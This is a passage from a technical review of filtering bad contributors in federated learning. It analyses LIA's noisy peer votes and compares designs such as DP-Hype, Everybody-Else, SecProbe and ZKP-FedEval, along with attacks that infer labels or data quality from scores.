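In the IID runs, all participants had the same mix of classes. For the non-IID runs, Rokvic and colleagues drew each participant's mix from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random sets of shares that add up to 1. Its parameter α controls how uneven the shares are, from the same mix for everyone when α is very large to only one class per participant when α is near zero. They used α = 0.1, a common choice for such tests. At that value, two random images from the same participant belong to the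 same class 55% of the time on CIFAR-10, compared with 10% for images from two different participants.

### What the filter caught

The table gives averages over eight runs, with standard deviations for recall and precision. The last two columns give these averages as numbers of contributors.

| Data | Recall | Precision | Bad contributors caught (of 30) | Honest contributors rejected (of 70) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
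| CIFAR-10, IID | 97.1% ± 3.5 | 91.9% ± 7.2 | 29.1 | 2.6 |
| CIFAR-10, non-IID | 93.8% ± 5.1 | 69.0% ± 6.3 | 28.1 | 12.6 |
| CIFAR-100, IID | 99.2% ± 2.2 | 98.0% ± 2.3 | 29.8 | 0.6 |
| CIFAR-100, non-IID | 92.5% ± 5.7 | 55.4% ± 3.9 | 27.8 | 22.3 |

On non-IID CIFAR-100, the filter rejected 28 of the 30 bad participants and 22 of the 70 honest ones, about half of the total. It judged 75.1% of participants correctly. Accepting everyone would have been correct for 70% of participants, but would have let in all the bad ones.

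The IID result for CIFAR-100 is close to what the vote noise alone would produce. The filter misjudged slightly under 1% of each group, and the tally formula gives an error of 0.6% when all 99 testers agree. The noise on the updates can therefore have added few errors, which supports the earlier conclusion that this noise must have been far below what whole-update protection requires.

### When few contributors are bad

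The filter's precision depends heavily on how many participants are bad. Suppose only 5 of 100 are bad and the filter makes errors at the same rates as before. On IID CIFAR-10, it would catch almost all 5 and wrongly reject 3 or 4 honest participants, so its precision would fall from 92% to 58%. On non-IID CIFAR-100, it would reject about 30 honest participants along with the bad ones, so its precision would be 13%.

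The error rates would probably get worse too, because LIA's k-means threshold always divides the contributors into two groups. In the easiest case, testers agree unanimously on every contributor, and only the vote noise separates the totals within each group. Even then, if none of the 100 contributors is bad, the threshold falls near the middle of the honest totals and the coordinator rejects about 50 honest parties. With 3 bad contributors, the threshold still splits the honest group, and the coordinator rejects about a third of the honest parties. The threshold cleanly separates honest from bad contributors only once there are about 5 bad ones.

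These figures were calculated, not simulated. The 30% share of bad contributors in the published simulations suits this threshold, but a federation of hospitals that vets its members would expect a far smaller share.

### Training settings

The filter also worked well only with certain training settings. Rokvic and colleagues varied the number of epochs and the learning rate (the size of each training step) on IID CIFAR-10. They measured the result with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

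| Epochs | Learning rate 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| 9 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

With 30% bad contributors, a score of 0.4 is close to chance. A coordinator that rejected each participant by coin flip would score about 0.38, and one that rejected everyone would score 0.46. Seven of the twelve settings score below 0.46.

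A vote depends only on whether the loss fell, not on how far, so it isn't obvious why small training steps should fail. One possible reason is that the noise on an update depends on the clipping limit, so a very small update gets as much noise as a large one. Another is that a bad contributor's random labels include some correct ones. A very small step on such data might lower the loss slightly, and testers would then vote for both good and bad updates.

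Rokvic and colleagues say that three to nine epochs are enough, which is true at a learning rate of 0.001. That was the highest rate they tried, so a higher one might work better or fail. They could choose the best setting because they knew which participants were bad. A real coordinator doesn't know this, so it would have to tune the filter on artificial faults or use settings from a similar task.

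### More participants

With 500 participants, precision on non-IID CIFAR-10 rose from 69% to 85% at the same reported ε. Rokvic and colleagues describe the filtering at this size as high quality at a reported ε of 0.75. They attribute the improvement to having more testers, who provide more samples of the different kinds of data and so help honest participants pass the threshold.

If the new testers have the same variety of data as the old ones, the expected share of testers who favour an update stays the same, and adding them mainly reduces the noise in the tally. With 99 testers, the filter rejected 18% of the honest contributors. If noise caused all these rejections and every honest contributor had the same expected support, 499 testers would reduce the figure to about 2%. A precision of 85% implies that the filter rejected about 7% of honest contributors, assuming that 30% of the participants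 were still bad and the filter caught nearly all of them.

Under these assumptions, noise explains most of the improvement but not all of the remaining errors. Some honest contributors probably fail because most testers' true votes are against them, and adding more testers of the same kind would not help them.

The calculation depends on how many of the 500 participants were bad. The setup description gives a share of 30%, but a later remark refers to a fixed number of corrupted participants. If that number stayed at 30, a precision of 85% would mean only about 5 wrong rejections among 470 honest participants, a much better result than with a 30% share.

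### Who gets rejected by mistake

Honest parties with unusual data are the most likely to lose these votes. Suppose a contributor has only pictures of cats. Training on them makes the model more likely to answer "cat", which can make it worse on other images. If the update lowers the probability the model gives to "truck" on a picture of a truck from 60% to 50%, the loss on that picture rises from 0.51 to 0.69. A tester who has pictures of trucks but none of cats will therefore vote against the update, even though all the contributor's labels are correct.

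Testers like this are common in the non-IID simulations. With α = 0.1 on CIFAR-10, about 63% of testers have no test images from a given class, compared with less than 1% in the IID case. The filter still accepted 82% of the honest contributors, partly because the k-means threshold compares them with bad contributors, whose totals tend to be even lower.

That comparison doesn't help a small minority. In a federation of 100 hospitals, five of which treat children, an update from one children's hospital could lower the loss for the other four and raise it for the other 95, giving a true total of −91. A hospital with random labels might get −99. At a reported ε of 1, the coordinator can't tell the two hospitals apart, because their expected totals after randomization differ by only 2 votes while the noise has a standard deviation of almost 10.

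The children's hospital may then lose any payment for its data, and the shared model will fit its patients less well because it was not trained on their data. If the federation tests each party only once, when it joins, as suggested, a wrong rejection may also be permanent.

According to Rokvic and colleagues, an additional benefit is that the votes can identify correctly labelled data that contribute little. This would be useful if such data only repeated what others already had. But a low vote total can also mean that the data help a few parties a lot, and the coordinator cannot tell from the total alone which is the case.

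In this kind of test, good data can score low because they differ from the scoring party's own. The same group's later personalized system, pFedLIA, uses low scores to identify parties with different data. Rokvic and colleagues illustrate this with 32 parties that each hold two of eight classes. LIA would count low scores between parties with different classes as votes against them, although nothing is wrong with their data.

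They also trained GPT-2, a small language model, to predict the next word in Norwegian, Swedish and Danish text. A single model trained by averaging all parties' updates failed to learn the task. pFedLIA sorted the parties into three groups that roughly matched the languages, without needing the number of groups in advance, and its loss came close to that of a model trained on all the data in one place.

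Grouping would suit the children's hospitals better than rejection because the four similar hospitals could recognize the fifth. But the coordinator would need to know who voted for whom, and LIA's noise hides this. At a reported ε of 1, a favourable vote from a similar hospital arrives as +1 only 62% of the time, and an unfavourable vote from any other hospital arrives as +1 38% of the time. With this much noise, four votes are too few to reveal the group. The published pFedLIA algorithm uses scores without noise, so its results don't show that grouping would work with private votes.

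*A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) also addresses the confusion between bad and unusual parties, but works with the gradients the server receives. It reports much better results than earlier methods when honest parties' data differ. Sudlow, Naline and Bouchenak (2026) describe the effects of data cleaning on fairness in federated learning as largely unexplored. Their study covers 21 automated cleaning methods for tabular data, with five real-world datasets and 2,365 workloads.

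### Is a missed bad contributor worse than a lost good one?

Rokvic and colleagues defend the low precision by arguing that a mislabelled batch can harm the model much more than losing a good one. They therefore treat recall as the most informative measure.

In an example with handwritten digits, random labels from 5 to 10% of participants ruined the model. In the non-IID simulations, filtering reduced the share of bad contributors among those accepted from 30% to about 3% on CIFAR-10 and 4.5% on CIFAR-100. Both shares are below the 5 to 10% that ruined the digit model, though the CIFAR-100 share is only slightly below it.

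On non-IID CIFAR-100, the coordinator removed 28 bad contributors and 22 good ones, so filtering would help overall even if a bad batch did only as much harm as a good batch did good. With 5 bad participants and the same error rates, the coordinator would remove about 30 good contributors and fewer than 5 bad ones. Filtering would then be worthwhile only if a bad batch did at least 6.5 times as much harm as a good batch did good.

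A more serious problem with the argument is that it treats good batches as interchangeable. They roughly are when the data is IID. If 22 of 70 honest participants drop out at random, the remaining 48 still have thousands of images from every part of the dataset. But on non-IID CIFAR-100, for any given class, only about two of the 70 honest participants have more than ten training images, and those two hold around 40% of the honest participants' images of that class. If the filter rejects both, the model may become much worse at recognizing the class while its average accuracy barely changes.

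The filtering results measure which contributors the coordinator rejected, not how well the resulting model performs, so they can't settle the question. A direct test would train one model with the accepted contributors and another with all the honest ones. It would then compare the models' accuracy for each class and each party, because average accuracy alone would hide most of the damage to small groups.

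### Harder faults and later rounds

Random labels on 90% of the images are easy to detect because they damage every class, so almost every tester sees the loss rise. Many real labelling errors are narrower. Suppose a contributor labels all its cats as dogs but everything else correctly. In the IID setting, a tester has about five cats among its 50 test images. If the update lowers the loss on the other 45 images by more than it raises the loss on the cats, the tester votes +1, and the model learns the mistake. A recall above 90% for random labels is therefore weak evidence of how well the votes detect errors of this kind, or contributors with only 20% of their labels wrong.

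The first round may also be the easiest to filter, because the starting model had seen only the small warm-up dataset and an honest contributor's 100 images could improve it noticeably. After many rounds, the same contributor's update might barely change the loss, and more testers would vote against the update by chance. A multi-round experiment could measure this and show whether the filter detects a contributor whose data go bad halfway through training.

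Simulating a single round also leaves out the privacy loss that builds up over repeated votes. Keeping each tester's total ε at 1 over all rounds would require far noisier votes, and recall and precision would almost certainly be much lower.

### Later versions and tests

The abstract of the 2024 version extends the claims to biased data and "real-world settings", reporting recall above 90%, and sometimes 100%, at ε ≤ 1. It gives no figure for precision, which was the weakest part of the earlier results. Rokvic's 2025 thesis goes beyond random labels to examine how biased, noisy and adversarial data affect both centralized and federated training.

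No independent group seems to have published a replication of LIA's filtering results. The 2025 tests of pFedLIA add evidence that a few epochs of training can reveal whose data are useful to whom, but they come from the same laboratory and don't test the noisy votes. The recall and precision figures for private voting therefore come mainly from the 2022 simulations, which used two image datasets and one kind of fault.

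## Experiments with pooled votes and hidden scores

Other designs avoid some of the accuracy loss that local noise causes in LIA. Some pool the parties' noisy answers, while others hide updates or scores with cryptography and add no noise. Their published experiments use different tasks from LIA's, so the results don't allow a direct ranking, but they show each design's tradeoffs.

### Voting on training settings

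Liebenow, Peinemann and Mohammadi, in *DP-Hype* (2026), have clients vote on hyperparameters, the settings that someone has to choose before training starts, such as the learning rate. The vote runs as follows:

1. The server publishes a list of candidate settings.
2. Each client trains a model with every candidate on its own data and measures how well each model does.
3. It gives a 1 to its k best candidates and a 0 to all the others.
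4. It adds Gaussian noise with variance σ²/n to each entry, where n is the number of clients.
5. Secure summation reveals only the noisy total for each candidate, and the server picks the highest.

Limiting each client to k votes limits the noise needed. If someone replaces all of a client's data, at most k ones turn into zeros and k zeros into ones. The list of totals then changes by 1 in up to 2k places, so its sensitivity is √(2k). Five votes per client therefore need √5, or about 2.2, times as much noise as one vote. The sensitivity doesn't depend on the number of candidates, so a list of 1,000 settings needs no more noise than a list of 10 for the same privacy guarantee. The guarantee is client-level because the calculation replaces everything the client holds.

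The n shares of noise add up to a variance of σ², however many clients there are. With k = 5, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the totals have a standard deviation of about 12.5 votes. With 100 clients, each has to add noise with a standard deviation of only 1.25 votes. If each added the full amount, as in the local model, the totals would have a standard deviation of 125 votes, more than the number of voters. Liebenow and colleagues list 12.5 as the variance, but it fits their formula only as a standard deviation. If their experiments used it as a variance, the real ε was about 4.

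They also prove a lower bound on the chance of picking a good setting. Let B be the number of bad candidates, and let γ be the gap between the least popular good candidate and the most popular bad one, before noise. Then

P(good winner) ≥ 1 − B · σ/(γ√π) · exp(−γ²/(4σ²)).

A bad candidate can win only if the noise closes the gap γ. The difference between two noise terms has variance 2σ², which gives the exponential in the bound, and any of the B bad candidates could win this way. Suppose 95 of 100 candidates are bad and the gap is 30% of the clients. With 100 clients, γ is 30 and the bound is below zero, so it guarantees nothing. With 250 clients and the same noise, γ is 75 and the bound is about 99.9%.

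### What the votes achieved

Liebenow and colleagues tested DP-Hype with 50, 100 and 250 clients on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and Adult (about 50,000 census records). Each client had five votes to cast among 100 candidate settings, many of them deliberately useless. The researchers compared the model trained with the winning setting to one trained with the best setting and to the average over all settings.

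On IID data, the winning setting performed close to the best one on all three datasets, even at small values of ε, and the vote became more reliable with more clients. On Adult, the vote sometimes chose a second-best setting. On non-IID data, accuracy on MNIST fell only slightly in the hardest case, while on CIFAR-10 both the winning setting and the best one did worse. The vote could also miss the best setting for the federation as a whole, because each client ranks settings only by how they perform on its own data.

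The hardest case had less class skew within each client than the hardest case in the LIA simulations. Two random images from the same client would share a class about 25% of the time on CIFAR-10, compared with 55% for LIA. The final models were also trained without privacy noise, so ε applies only to the vote.

A comparison with Feathers, an earlier method that adds noise locally, shows the benefit of pooling. Feathers did not originally satisfy differential privacy, so Liebenow and colleagues first capped its loss values and corrected its privacy accounting. With 250 clients on MNIST, Feathers fell to 44.1% accuracy at ε = 0.5, while DP-Hype stayed as accurate as it was at larger budgets. On CIFAR-10, Feathers fell to 38.9% even at the larger budget of ε = 3.

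Another experiment is directly relevant to LIA's decision to keep only the sign of a score. Each client reported the accuracies of its five best candidates instead of giving each a vote of 1. On non-IID CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, this gave clearly worse results than plain votes at ε = 3 and below. The noise has to be large enough to hide a change from 0 to 1, but real accuracies are rarely near 1, so the signal is weaker under the same noise.

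With 100 clients, the vote took only 28 seconds, and each client uploaded about 61 kilobytes. With 250 clients, it took a little over three minutes. Training 100 models on each client added about a minute with 100 clients on the image datasets, but these were small networks, and a large model would take far longer.

### If the candidates were updates

DP-Hype has a much easier task than LIA because its candidates are public. A learning rate of 0.1 reveals nothing about anyone's data, so only the votes need protection. LIA's updates also need noise because they reveal something about the data. Pooling the votes would not reduce that noise, so the 54% ceiling for whole-update protection would remain.

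The vote would also serve a different purpose. DP-Hype has to pick only one good option, and a slightly worse choice does little harm, but a filter has to judge every contributor separately. To keep the limit on votes, each tester could name the k worst updates. Suppose 30 of 100 contributors are bad and all the testers can tell which. If each of 99 testers names five of the 30 at random, a bad contributor gets about 16 votes and a good one gets none. With noise of 12.5 votes and a threshold halfway between those counts, the coordinator misjudges about a quarter of the contributors. If each tester names all 30, the noise rises to about 31 votes, but every bad contributor gets 99 votes and the error falls to about 5%.

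So a larger k helps here if the coordinator knows roughly how many contributors are bad. If only five were bad, each tester with 30 votes would have to name 25 honest contributors. Liebenow and colleagues saw both effects in simulations with 250 clients. With one vote per client and many good settings, the votes were spread too thinly. When k was large and few settings were good, clients had to vote for bad ones.

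Another option is to have each tester judge only a few updates. Liebenow and colleagues tried an extreme version, in which each client evaluated one setting and the server averaged the noisy losses for each setting. The result was no better than guessing, even without noise, because 250 clients divided among 100 settings leave only two or three evaluations per setting.

Finally, a federation needs to choose its learning rate only once, but updates arrive in every round, so the privacy losses would add up.

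### Scoring parties without seeing their updates

Secure summation can also hide the updates, if the parties can judge one another from the combined model. *Beyond Leave-One-Out* (Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score called Everybody-Else that does this without adding noise.

The benchmark for such scores is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain. A party's Shapley value is a weighted average of what it adds to every possible group of the other parties. With nine parties there are 512 groups to evaluate, and the server would need each party's separate update to build a model for each group. A common shortcut, Leave-One-Out, measures only how much worse the full model becomes without one party's update. Under secure summation, only that party can remove its own update, so it would have to score itself.

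In Everybody-Else, each party instead measures the combined value of all the other parties. Using the models it has, it compares the full model with a model that contains only its own update. It also removes its own update from the full model and compares the result with the starting model. It reports both differences, and the server averages them. A party's score is the sum of the other parties' reports, rescaled so that all the scores add up to the value of the full model.

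Suppose hospitals A, B and C train together, and the table gives the gain in accuracy over the starting model for each combination of updates:

| Updates in the model | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| A only | 6 |
| B only | 4 |
| C only | 2 |
| A and B | 9 |
| A and C | 7 |
| B and C | 5 |
| All three | 10 |

Hospital A finds that B and C add 10 − 6 = 4 points to its own update and gain 5 points without it. It reports the average, 4.5, for B and C. B reports 6.5 for A and C, and C reports 8.5 for A and B. Each hospital's score is the sum of the other two hospitals' reports, so A scores 6.5 + 8.5 = 15, B scores 13 and C scores 11. Scaled to a total of 10, the scores are 3.8, 3.3 and 2.8.

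The Shapley values are 5.3, 3.3 and 1.3. Everybody-Else gives the same order but puts the scores closer together, because every report on one hospital is also a report on another. If the hospitals divided a payment by score, C would get 28% instead of 13%. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues give an example in which a party that adds nothing to any group still receives a quarter of the total. Before measuring the distance between their scores and the Shapley values, they subtract the lowest score and divide by the mean. In the hospital example, this would make the two sets of scores identical, so their distance measure doesn't capture the effect on payments.

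The ranking did well in experiments. Nine clients with non-IID data trained on three medical image collections and CIFAR-10. The table gives the rank correlation with the true Shapley value, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation:

| Data | Everybody-Else | Leave-One-Out |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Brain scans | 0.97 | 0.52 |
| Tissue with and without cancer | 0.84 | 0.75 |
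| CIFAR-10 | 0.84 | 0.48 |

With 15 clients and an approximate Shapley value as the benchmark, Everybody-Else still scored between 0.84 and 0.87, while Leave-One-Out dropped to between 0.43 and 0.68. Weighting updates by score during training also gave a better model than plain averaging, and came close to weighting by the approximate Shapley value, in a test where the share of random labels rose in steps from 0% for the first client to 100% for the ninth.

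These results depend on a test set that every client can see, with equal numbers of images from each class. This removes the disagreements between testers that cause problems for LIA on non-IID data. But peer testing is meant for federations that have no such set, and contributors could fit their updates to a test set they can see. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues suggest that clients could generate synthetic test data, with differential privacy if necessary, but they don't test this in their experiments.

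In Evaluate-Everyone-Else, an earlier version by Pejó and Jaramillo Velez, each hospital uses its own data instead of a shared test set to compare the full model with one that contains only its own update. Their only evidence is a small demonstration in which they divided a breast cancer dataset among three clients, added a different amount of noise to each part, and found that the scores were much closer to the Shapley value than self-evaluation was.

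Jaramillo Velez and colleagues describe Everybody-Else as resistant to manipulation because a party's report doesn't count towards its own score. They acknowledge that a party can lower the others' scores by reporting less, and they suggest using a median or checking for unusual reports. The problem is more serious than this, because the scores of A and B both include C's report, so whether A ranks above B depends only on which of them reported less. Rescaling also means that a party raises its own score when it lowers the others'. If A reported 0 instead of 4.5, its score would rise from 3.8 to 5.

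### What encryption leaves exposed

Jaramillo Velez and colleagues object to noise as an alternative because they conclude that an earlier method, which adds it to updates before evaluation, severely degrades utility. The 54% ceiling supports this conclusion for whole updates.

But secure summation does not limit what the result reveals. In Everybody-Else, every hospital receives the exact combined model in every round. Hospital B can subtract its own update to get the exact sum of A's and C's. If C shares its update with B, they can work out A's. The guarantee therefore holds only if clients don't collude, and even without collusion the finished model may reveal training records. Differential privacy would limit what the published model reveals in both cases.

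A federation could use both, with each party adding a share of the noise, but with only nine hospitals the noise would still be large relative to the average update. At ε = 1 with whole-update protection, the average of nine updates clipped to length C needs noise of about 1.1C in every coordinate, while the average itself has length at most C. The objection is therefore fair at the scale of these experiments, but without the noise there is no differential privacy guarantee.

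Pooled noise is far less damaging when the published result is small. In *Federated Computation of ROC and PR Curves*, Xu and Cormode (2026) combine it with secure summation to evaluate a shared model that gives each record a score, such as a risk of disease. For every possible cut-off, an ROC curve plots the share of true cases that score above it against the share of non-cases that do. Xu and Cormode note that, according to earlier research, even such a summary can leak sensitive information.

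In their method, each client sorts the model's scores into bins and counts the scores in each bin, separately for records with and without the condition. It adds a share of noise to every count, and secure summation reveals the noisy totals. The server uses them to estimate quantiles, the scores below which given shares of the records fall, and draws a smooth curve through them. Because the counts are added together, the result, unlike LIA's votes, does not depend on how the records are distributed among the clients.

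Xu and Cormode measure error as the area between the true curve and the estimated one. If neither group's scores bunch up too tightly, they prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, this error is at most proportional to

1/Q + 1/(n₊ε) + 1/(n₋ε),

where Q is the number of quantiles, and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of records with and without the condition. On three datasets of 33,000 to 581,000 records, about 100 quantiles were often enough for an error near 0.001, and errors stayed low at values of ε up to 1. The clients needed about 1.5 seconds for the summation step and sent less than a megabyte each.

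The guarantee is record-level and covers one curve for one model. With 100 quantiles and ε = 1, the noise in each bin has a standard deviation of about 13 records. If the testers had to divide that ε among 99 curves to judge 99 updates from the same test records, the standard deviation would rise to about 1,260 records. In LIA's simulations, 99 testers had only 4,950 test images in total.

### Choosing participants at random

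SecProbe, introduced in *Privacy-Preserving Collaborative Deep Learning with Unreliable Participants* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018), is designed to hide the scores by making their effect uncertain. Zhao, Wang and colleagues treat the quality of a party's data as a secret in itself. A hospital may not want its partners to know that its records are worse than theirs, and if the server dropped the worst updates, the partners might work out whose they were.

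The server scores each uploaded model on a validation set of its own, then uses the exponential mechanism to choose which ones to average. This is a standard way to make a private choice from a list. It picks option r with a probability proportional to

exp(ε · u(r) / (2Δ)),

where u(r) is the option's score and Δ is the most that a score can change when one protected unit changes. Better options are more likely to win, but none is certain to. SecProbe draws K models one after another and spends ε/K on each draw.

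Zhao and colleagues let scores in their regression task range from −1 to 1, and set Δ to 1. In one typical setting, the server draws 15 models from 30 with ε = 1. A model with the highest possible score is then only e^(2/30), or 1.07, times as likely to be picked in a given draw as one with the lowest. If half the models had the highest score and half the lowest, the server would pick an average of 7.7 high-scoring models, compared with 7.5 if it picked at random.

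The reported results are therefore hard to explain. Zhao and colleagues replaced 20 to 60% of the unreliable participants' data with random noise. They found that SecProbe remained almost as accurate as it was without any unreliable participants, while rival methods got much worse. The selection rule at these settings is too weak to produce such a difference.

A smaller Δ would give the scores enough influence on the draws. The privacy proof applies to one record in the validation set, and each score is an average over all the records. With 10,000 validation records, as in the census experiment, one record can change a score by no more than 0.0002. If Δ were set to that value, a model that scored 0.02 higher than another would be 28 times as likely to win a draw, with the same ε for the validation record. But the draws would no longer hide the quality of a participant's data, because replacing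 a bad dataset with a good one changes the result on many validation records at once. At Δ = 1, the draws hide one participant's whole score with ε = 1, but only because the score hardly affects them.

The random choice helps unusual participants because their models can be selected even with low scores. Zhao and colleagues removed the youngest and oldest people from the census data and gave their records to a few special participants, so the server's validation set contained nobody of those ages. The final model did worse on these age groups, but it improved as the number of special participants grew.

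SecProbe also keeps the scores private only from the other participants. The server receives the exact scores, though each party protects its training records by adding noise to the loss function it trains on. ε applies to a single training epoch, but the regression model needed more than 150 communication rounds to reach its target error.

### Proving that a loss is low

None of these designs checks that a party's report is true. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic message that convinces others that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it, could in principle do so. *ZKP-FedEval* (Commey, Appiah and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to evaluating a shared model. The server publishes the model, a threshold and a one-time number that prevents clients from reusing old proofs. Each client computes its loss on its own data, then sends a proof that the loss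 is below the threshold or reports a failure. The server checks and counts the proofs.

On MNIST, a client took 0.4 to 0.5 seconds to evaluate the model and produce its proof, and the server took about 0.3 seconds to check it. The proof was under a kilobyte. For a smaller network that recognizes physical activities from smartphone sensors, each step took at most a little over 0.1 seconds.

The design calls for a proof that covers the whole calculation, from the model's parameters to the loss, but Commey and colleagues acknowledge that the current version checks only the comparison with the threshold. A client can therefore invent a loss below the threshold and produce a valid proof for it. The measured times are little guide to those of a full version, which would have to cover every operation in the network. Even a full version would need some way to tie the proof to genuine test data, and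 it would not stop a client from falsely reporting a failure.

The protocol also tells the server, without any noise, whether each named client passed, whereas LIA's testers randomize this kind of answer. If the server can ask about the same model again with different thresholds, it can halve the range of possible losses each time. Ten questions would narrow a loss between 0 and 2 to an interval of about 0.002.

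A tester could combine proofs with noise by proving that it calculated its vote correctly and then randomized it with the agreed probability, without revealing the true vote. Commey and colleagues mention differentially private mechanisms as possible future work but did not use any in their experiments.

### Trust, disclosure and cost

The table compares the designs with LIA. In all of them, some protection depends on parties following the protocol.

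| Design | Trust required | What others learn | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIA | Parties vote honestly, but nobody has to see their exact votes or updates | Noisy updates, and each tester's noisy votes | Noise from every party, and many wrong rejections on non-IID data |
| DP-Hype | Secure summation works, and enough clients add their share of noise | Noisy totals, with client-level privacy | Each client trains a model for every candidate |
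| Everybody-Else | Clients report honestly and don't collude | The exact combined model, and each client's exact report to the server | A shared test set, and no differential privacy |
| SecProbe | The server keeps all the scores secret | The average of randomly chosen noisy models | A validation set on the server, and very weak selection at the published settings |
| ZKP-FedEval | Clients enter their real loss, and whoever generates the proof system's keys does so honestly | Whether each client passed, without noise | Under a second per client, but a full proof would take much longer |
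| Federated ROC curves | Secure summation works, and clients report honest counts | A noisy curve for one model, with record-level privacy | About 1.5 seconds and less than a megabyte per client, but many test records |

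## Attacks on scores and dishonest voters

Published attacks show that exact test scores and unprotected updates can reveal private data, which is a good reason to add noise to both. But noise also makes a vote easier to manipulate, because a dishonest tester can choose not to add it. In LIA, about 20% of the testers could cancel a unanimous verdict from the rest by leaving out the noise.

### What a loss value reveals

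A single loss value can identify every label in a small test set. Suppose a tester holds two patients' records, and a contributor's model gives the first patient a 2/3 probability of being ill and the second a probability of 0.8. The loss on each record is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true answer. The average loss then depends on who is ill:

| First patient | Second patient | Average loss |
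|---|---|---|
| Ill | Ill | 0.31 |
| Healthy | Ill | 0.66 |
| Ill | Healthy | 1.01 |
| Healthy | Healthy | 1.35 |

All four values differ, so anyone who knows the model's predictions can work out both diagnoses from the loss.

*Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2021) proved that an attacker can recover every label from a single log-loss score, for any number of records and classes, if the attacker can choose the prediction for each record and the score has enough decimal places. With ordinary computer precision, the attacker needs more scores. In tests on four real datasets of 306 to 25,000 records, the attack recovered every label using one score for every five records. The smallest dataset recorded whether patients had survived, and the attack identified those who had died from about 60 scores. The calculation for the largest dataset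 took about 53 milliseconds.

In simulations with yes-or-no labels, Aggarwal and colleagues recovered every label even when the noise added to the scores was about as large as the score itself, though they needed more scores. Their method works because log-loss has no upper limit. A model that gives the true answer a probability close to zero gets a very large loss, so an attacker can choose predictions that make the possible scores differ by more than the noise. Differential privacy rules this out by requiring a limit on how much one record can change the noiseless score.

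A contributor in LIA sends a last layer and can't set a prediction for each of the tester's records. It usually doesn't know what the records are either, so recovering all the labels would be much harder. The finding is still a warning for pFedLIA, where a coordinator that groups the parties receives their exact scores.

LIA's one-bit vote reveals less. If the old model gave both patients a probability of 1/2, its average loss was 0.69 regardless of which patients were ill. The true vote is then +1 in the first two rows of the table and −1 in the last two, so it reveals the second patient's diagnosis but nothing about the first's. If the tester also randomizes the vote at a reported ε of 1, the second patient's diagnosis also stays uncertain.

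An exact vote carries at most 1 bit of information, while a vote with this much noise carries at most 0.044 bits about the true vote. All 99 noisy votes from one tester therefore carry at most 4.3 bits on average. The labels of 50 images in ten classes can contain up to 166 bits, so the votes can't reveal them all. But a few bits can reveal one patient's diagnosis if many of the updates depend on the same record.

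### Fitting a model to the test data

A contributor can also use feedback to fit its model to the test data without learning what the records are. If 99 models guess at random on 50 yes-or-no questions, they will get 25 right on average, but the best of them will get about 34 right by luck. That model scores 68% on the test, though it will be right only half the time on new questions.

Feedback makes the problem worse when people use each score to design their next attempt. Blum and Hardt (2015) studied this in *The Ladder* for machine learning competitions, where entrants submit many models and see their scores on a public leaderboard. With the method used by Kaggle, a competition platform, the error in the scores can grow in proportion to √k, where k is the number of submissions. Blum and Hardt's alternative publishes a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin,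 and otherwise repeats the old score. With n test records, its error is at most of order (log(k)/n)^(1/3), while no method can guarantee an error below order (log(k)/n)^(1/2).

In a simulated attack, Kaggle's scores quickly became inaccurate, while the Ladder's had only a small bias. On submissions from a real competition, the Ladder produced nearly the same leaderboard as Kaggle's method, because the entrants had overfitted very little.

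*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains that differential privacy also limits overfitting. If no single test record has much effect on the feedback, no single record can have much effect on a model built from that feedback. The model should therefore do about as well on a new record as on a test record from the same source. With δ = 0, its expected accuracy on the test set is at most e^ε times its accuracy on new data. At ε = 0.1, a model with a true accuracy of 60% can score at most about 66% on average. At ε = 1, the limit for the same model is above 100% and therefore useless. The total ε for a LIA tester's 99 votes is far higher than 1.

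Short answers also limit overfitting, even without noise. Someone who has seen k bits of feedback could end up with at most 2^k different models, and a large enough test set will give accurate scores for all of them. In LIA, the testers send their votes to the coordinator, so a contributor may learn only whether the coordinator accepted its update. Suppose this is its only feedback, and the testers' 4,950 images come from the same distribution as new data. After ten decisions, the contributor's final model has at most a 5% chance of scoring more than 3.2 percentage points too high on those images. After 100 decisions, the margin is 8.5 points.

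Contributors get more feedback by sharing their results, so 99 who collude can collect 99 decisions in one round. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) reports a similar effect for the Ladder, where the test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts one entrant controls.

Dwork and colleagues stress that a short answer isn't necessarily private, since a single bit can reveal a fact about one person. A federation that wants to keep its test records secret still needs to add noise, even if one-bit decisions are enough to prevent overfitting.

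### Ranking parties despite encryption

Secure summation hides individual updates, but the totals can still reveal whose data are good. Suppose three hospitals, A, B and C, train in pairs, and each pair's combined update scores the average of the two hospitals' data quality. If A and B score 6, A and C score 5, and B and C score 4, the server can work out that A's data rate 7, B's 5 and C's 3.

Real training is less predictable, so Pejó, Tótth and Biczók (2020), in *Quality Inference in Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, used a simple scoring system. If a round improves the model more than the previous round did, each of its participants gains a point and each participant in the previous round loses one. If a round makes the model worse, each of its participants loses a point. The server needs only a small test set and a list of who took part in each round.

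The simulated federations had 5, 25 and 100 parties, with 2, 5 and 10 parties respectively participating in each of 100 rounds. The share of random labels rose in equal steps from none for the best party to all for the worst. In all 12 combinations of federation size, image dataset and network type, the scores ranked the parties better than chance, though the ranking became less accurate as the number of parties grew. An attacker who reversed its updates scored 23 to 27 points below the honest parties in a federation of five, but only 1.4 to 5 points below them in a federation of 100.

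The system by Andreina and colleagues, where clients vote on the combined model, could leak information in the same way. Each rejected round is evidence against every client who contributed to it, so the results of many rounds could show whose data are poor, even if every vote is private.

Pejó and colleagues suggest several defences. The simplest is to have every party take part in every round, which leaves no differences between groups to compare. The server can also hide who took part or add client-level noise to the total, but the noise required would make the model much less useful.

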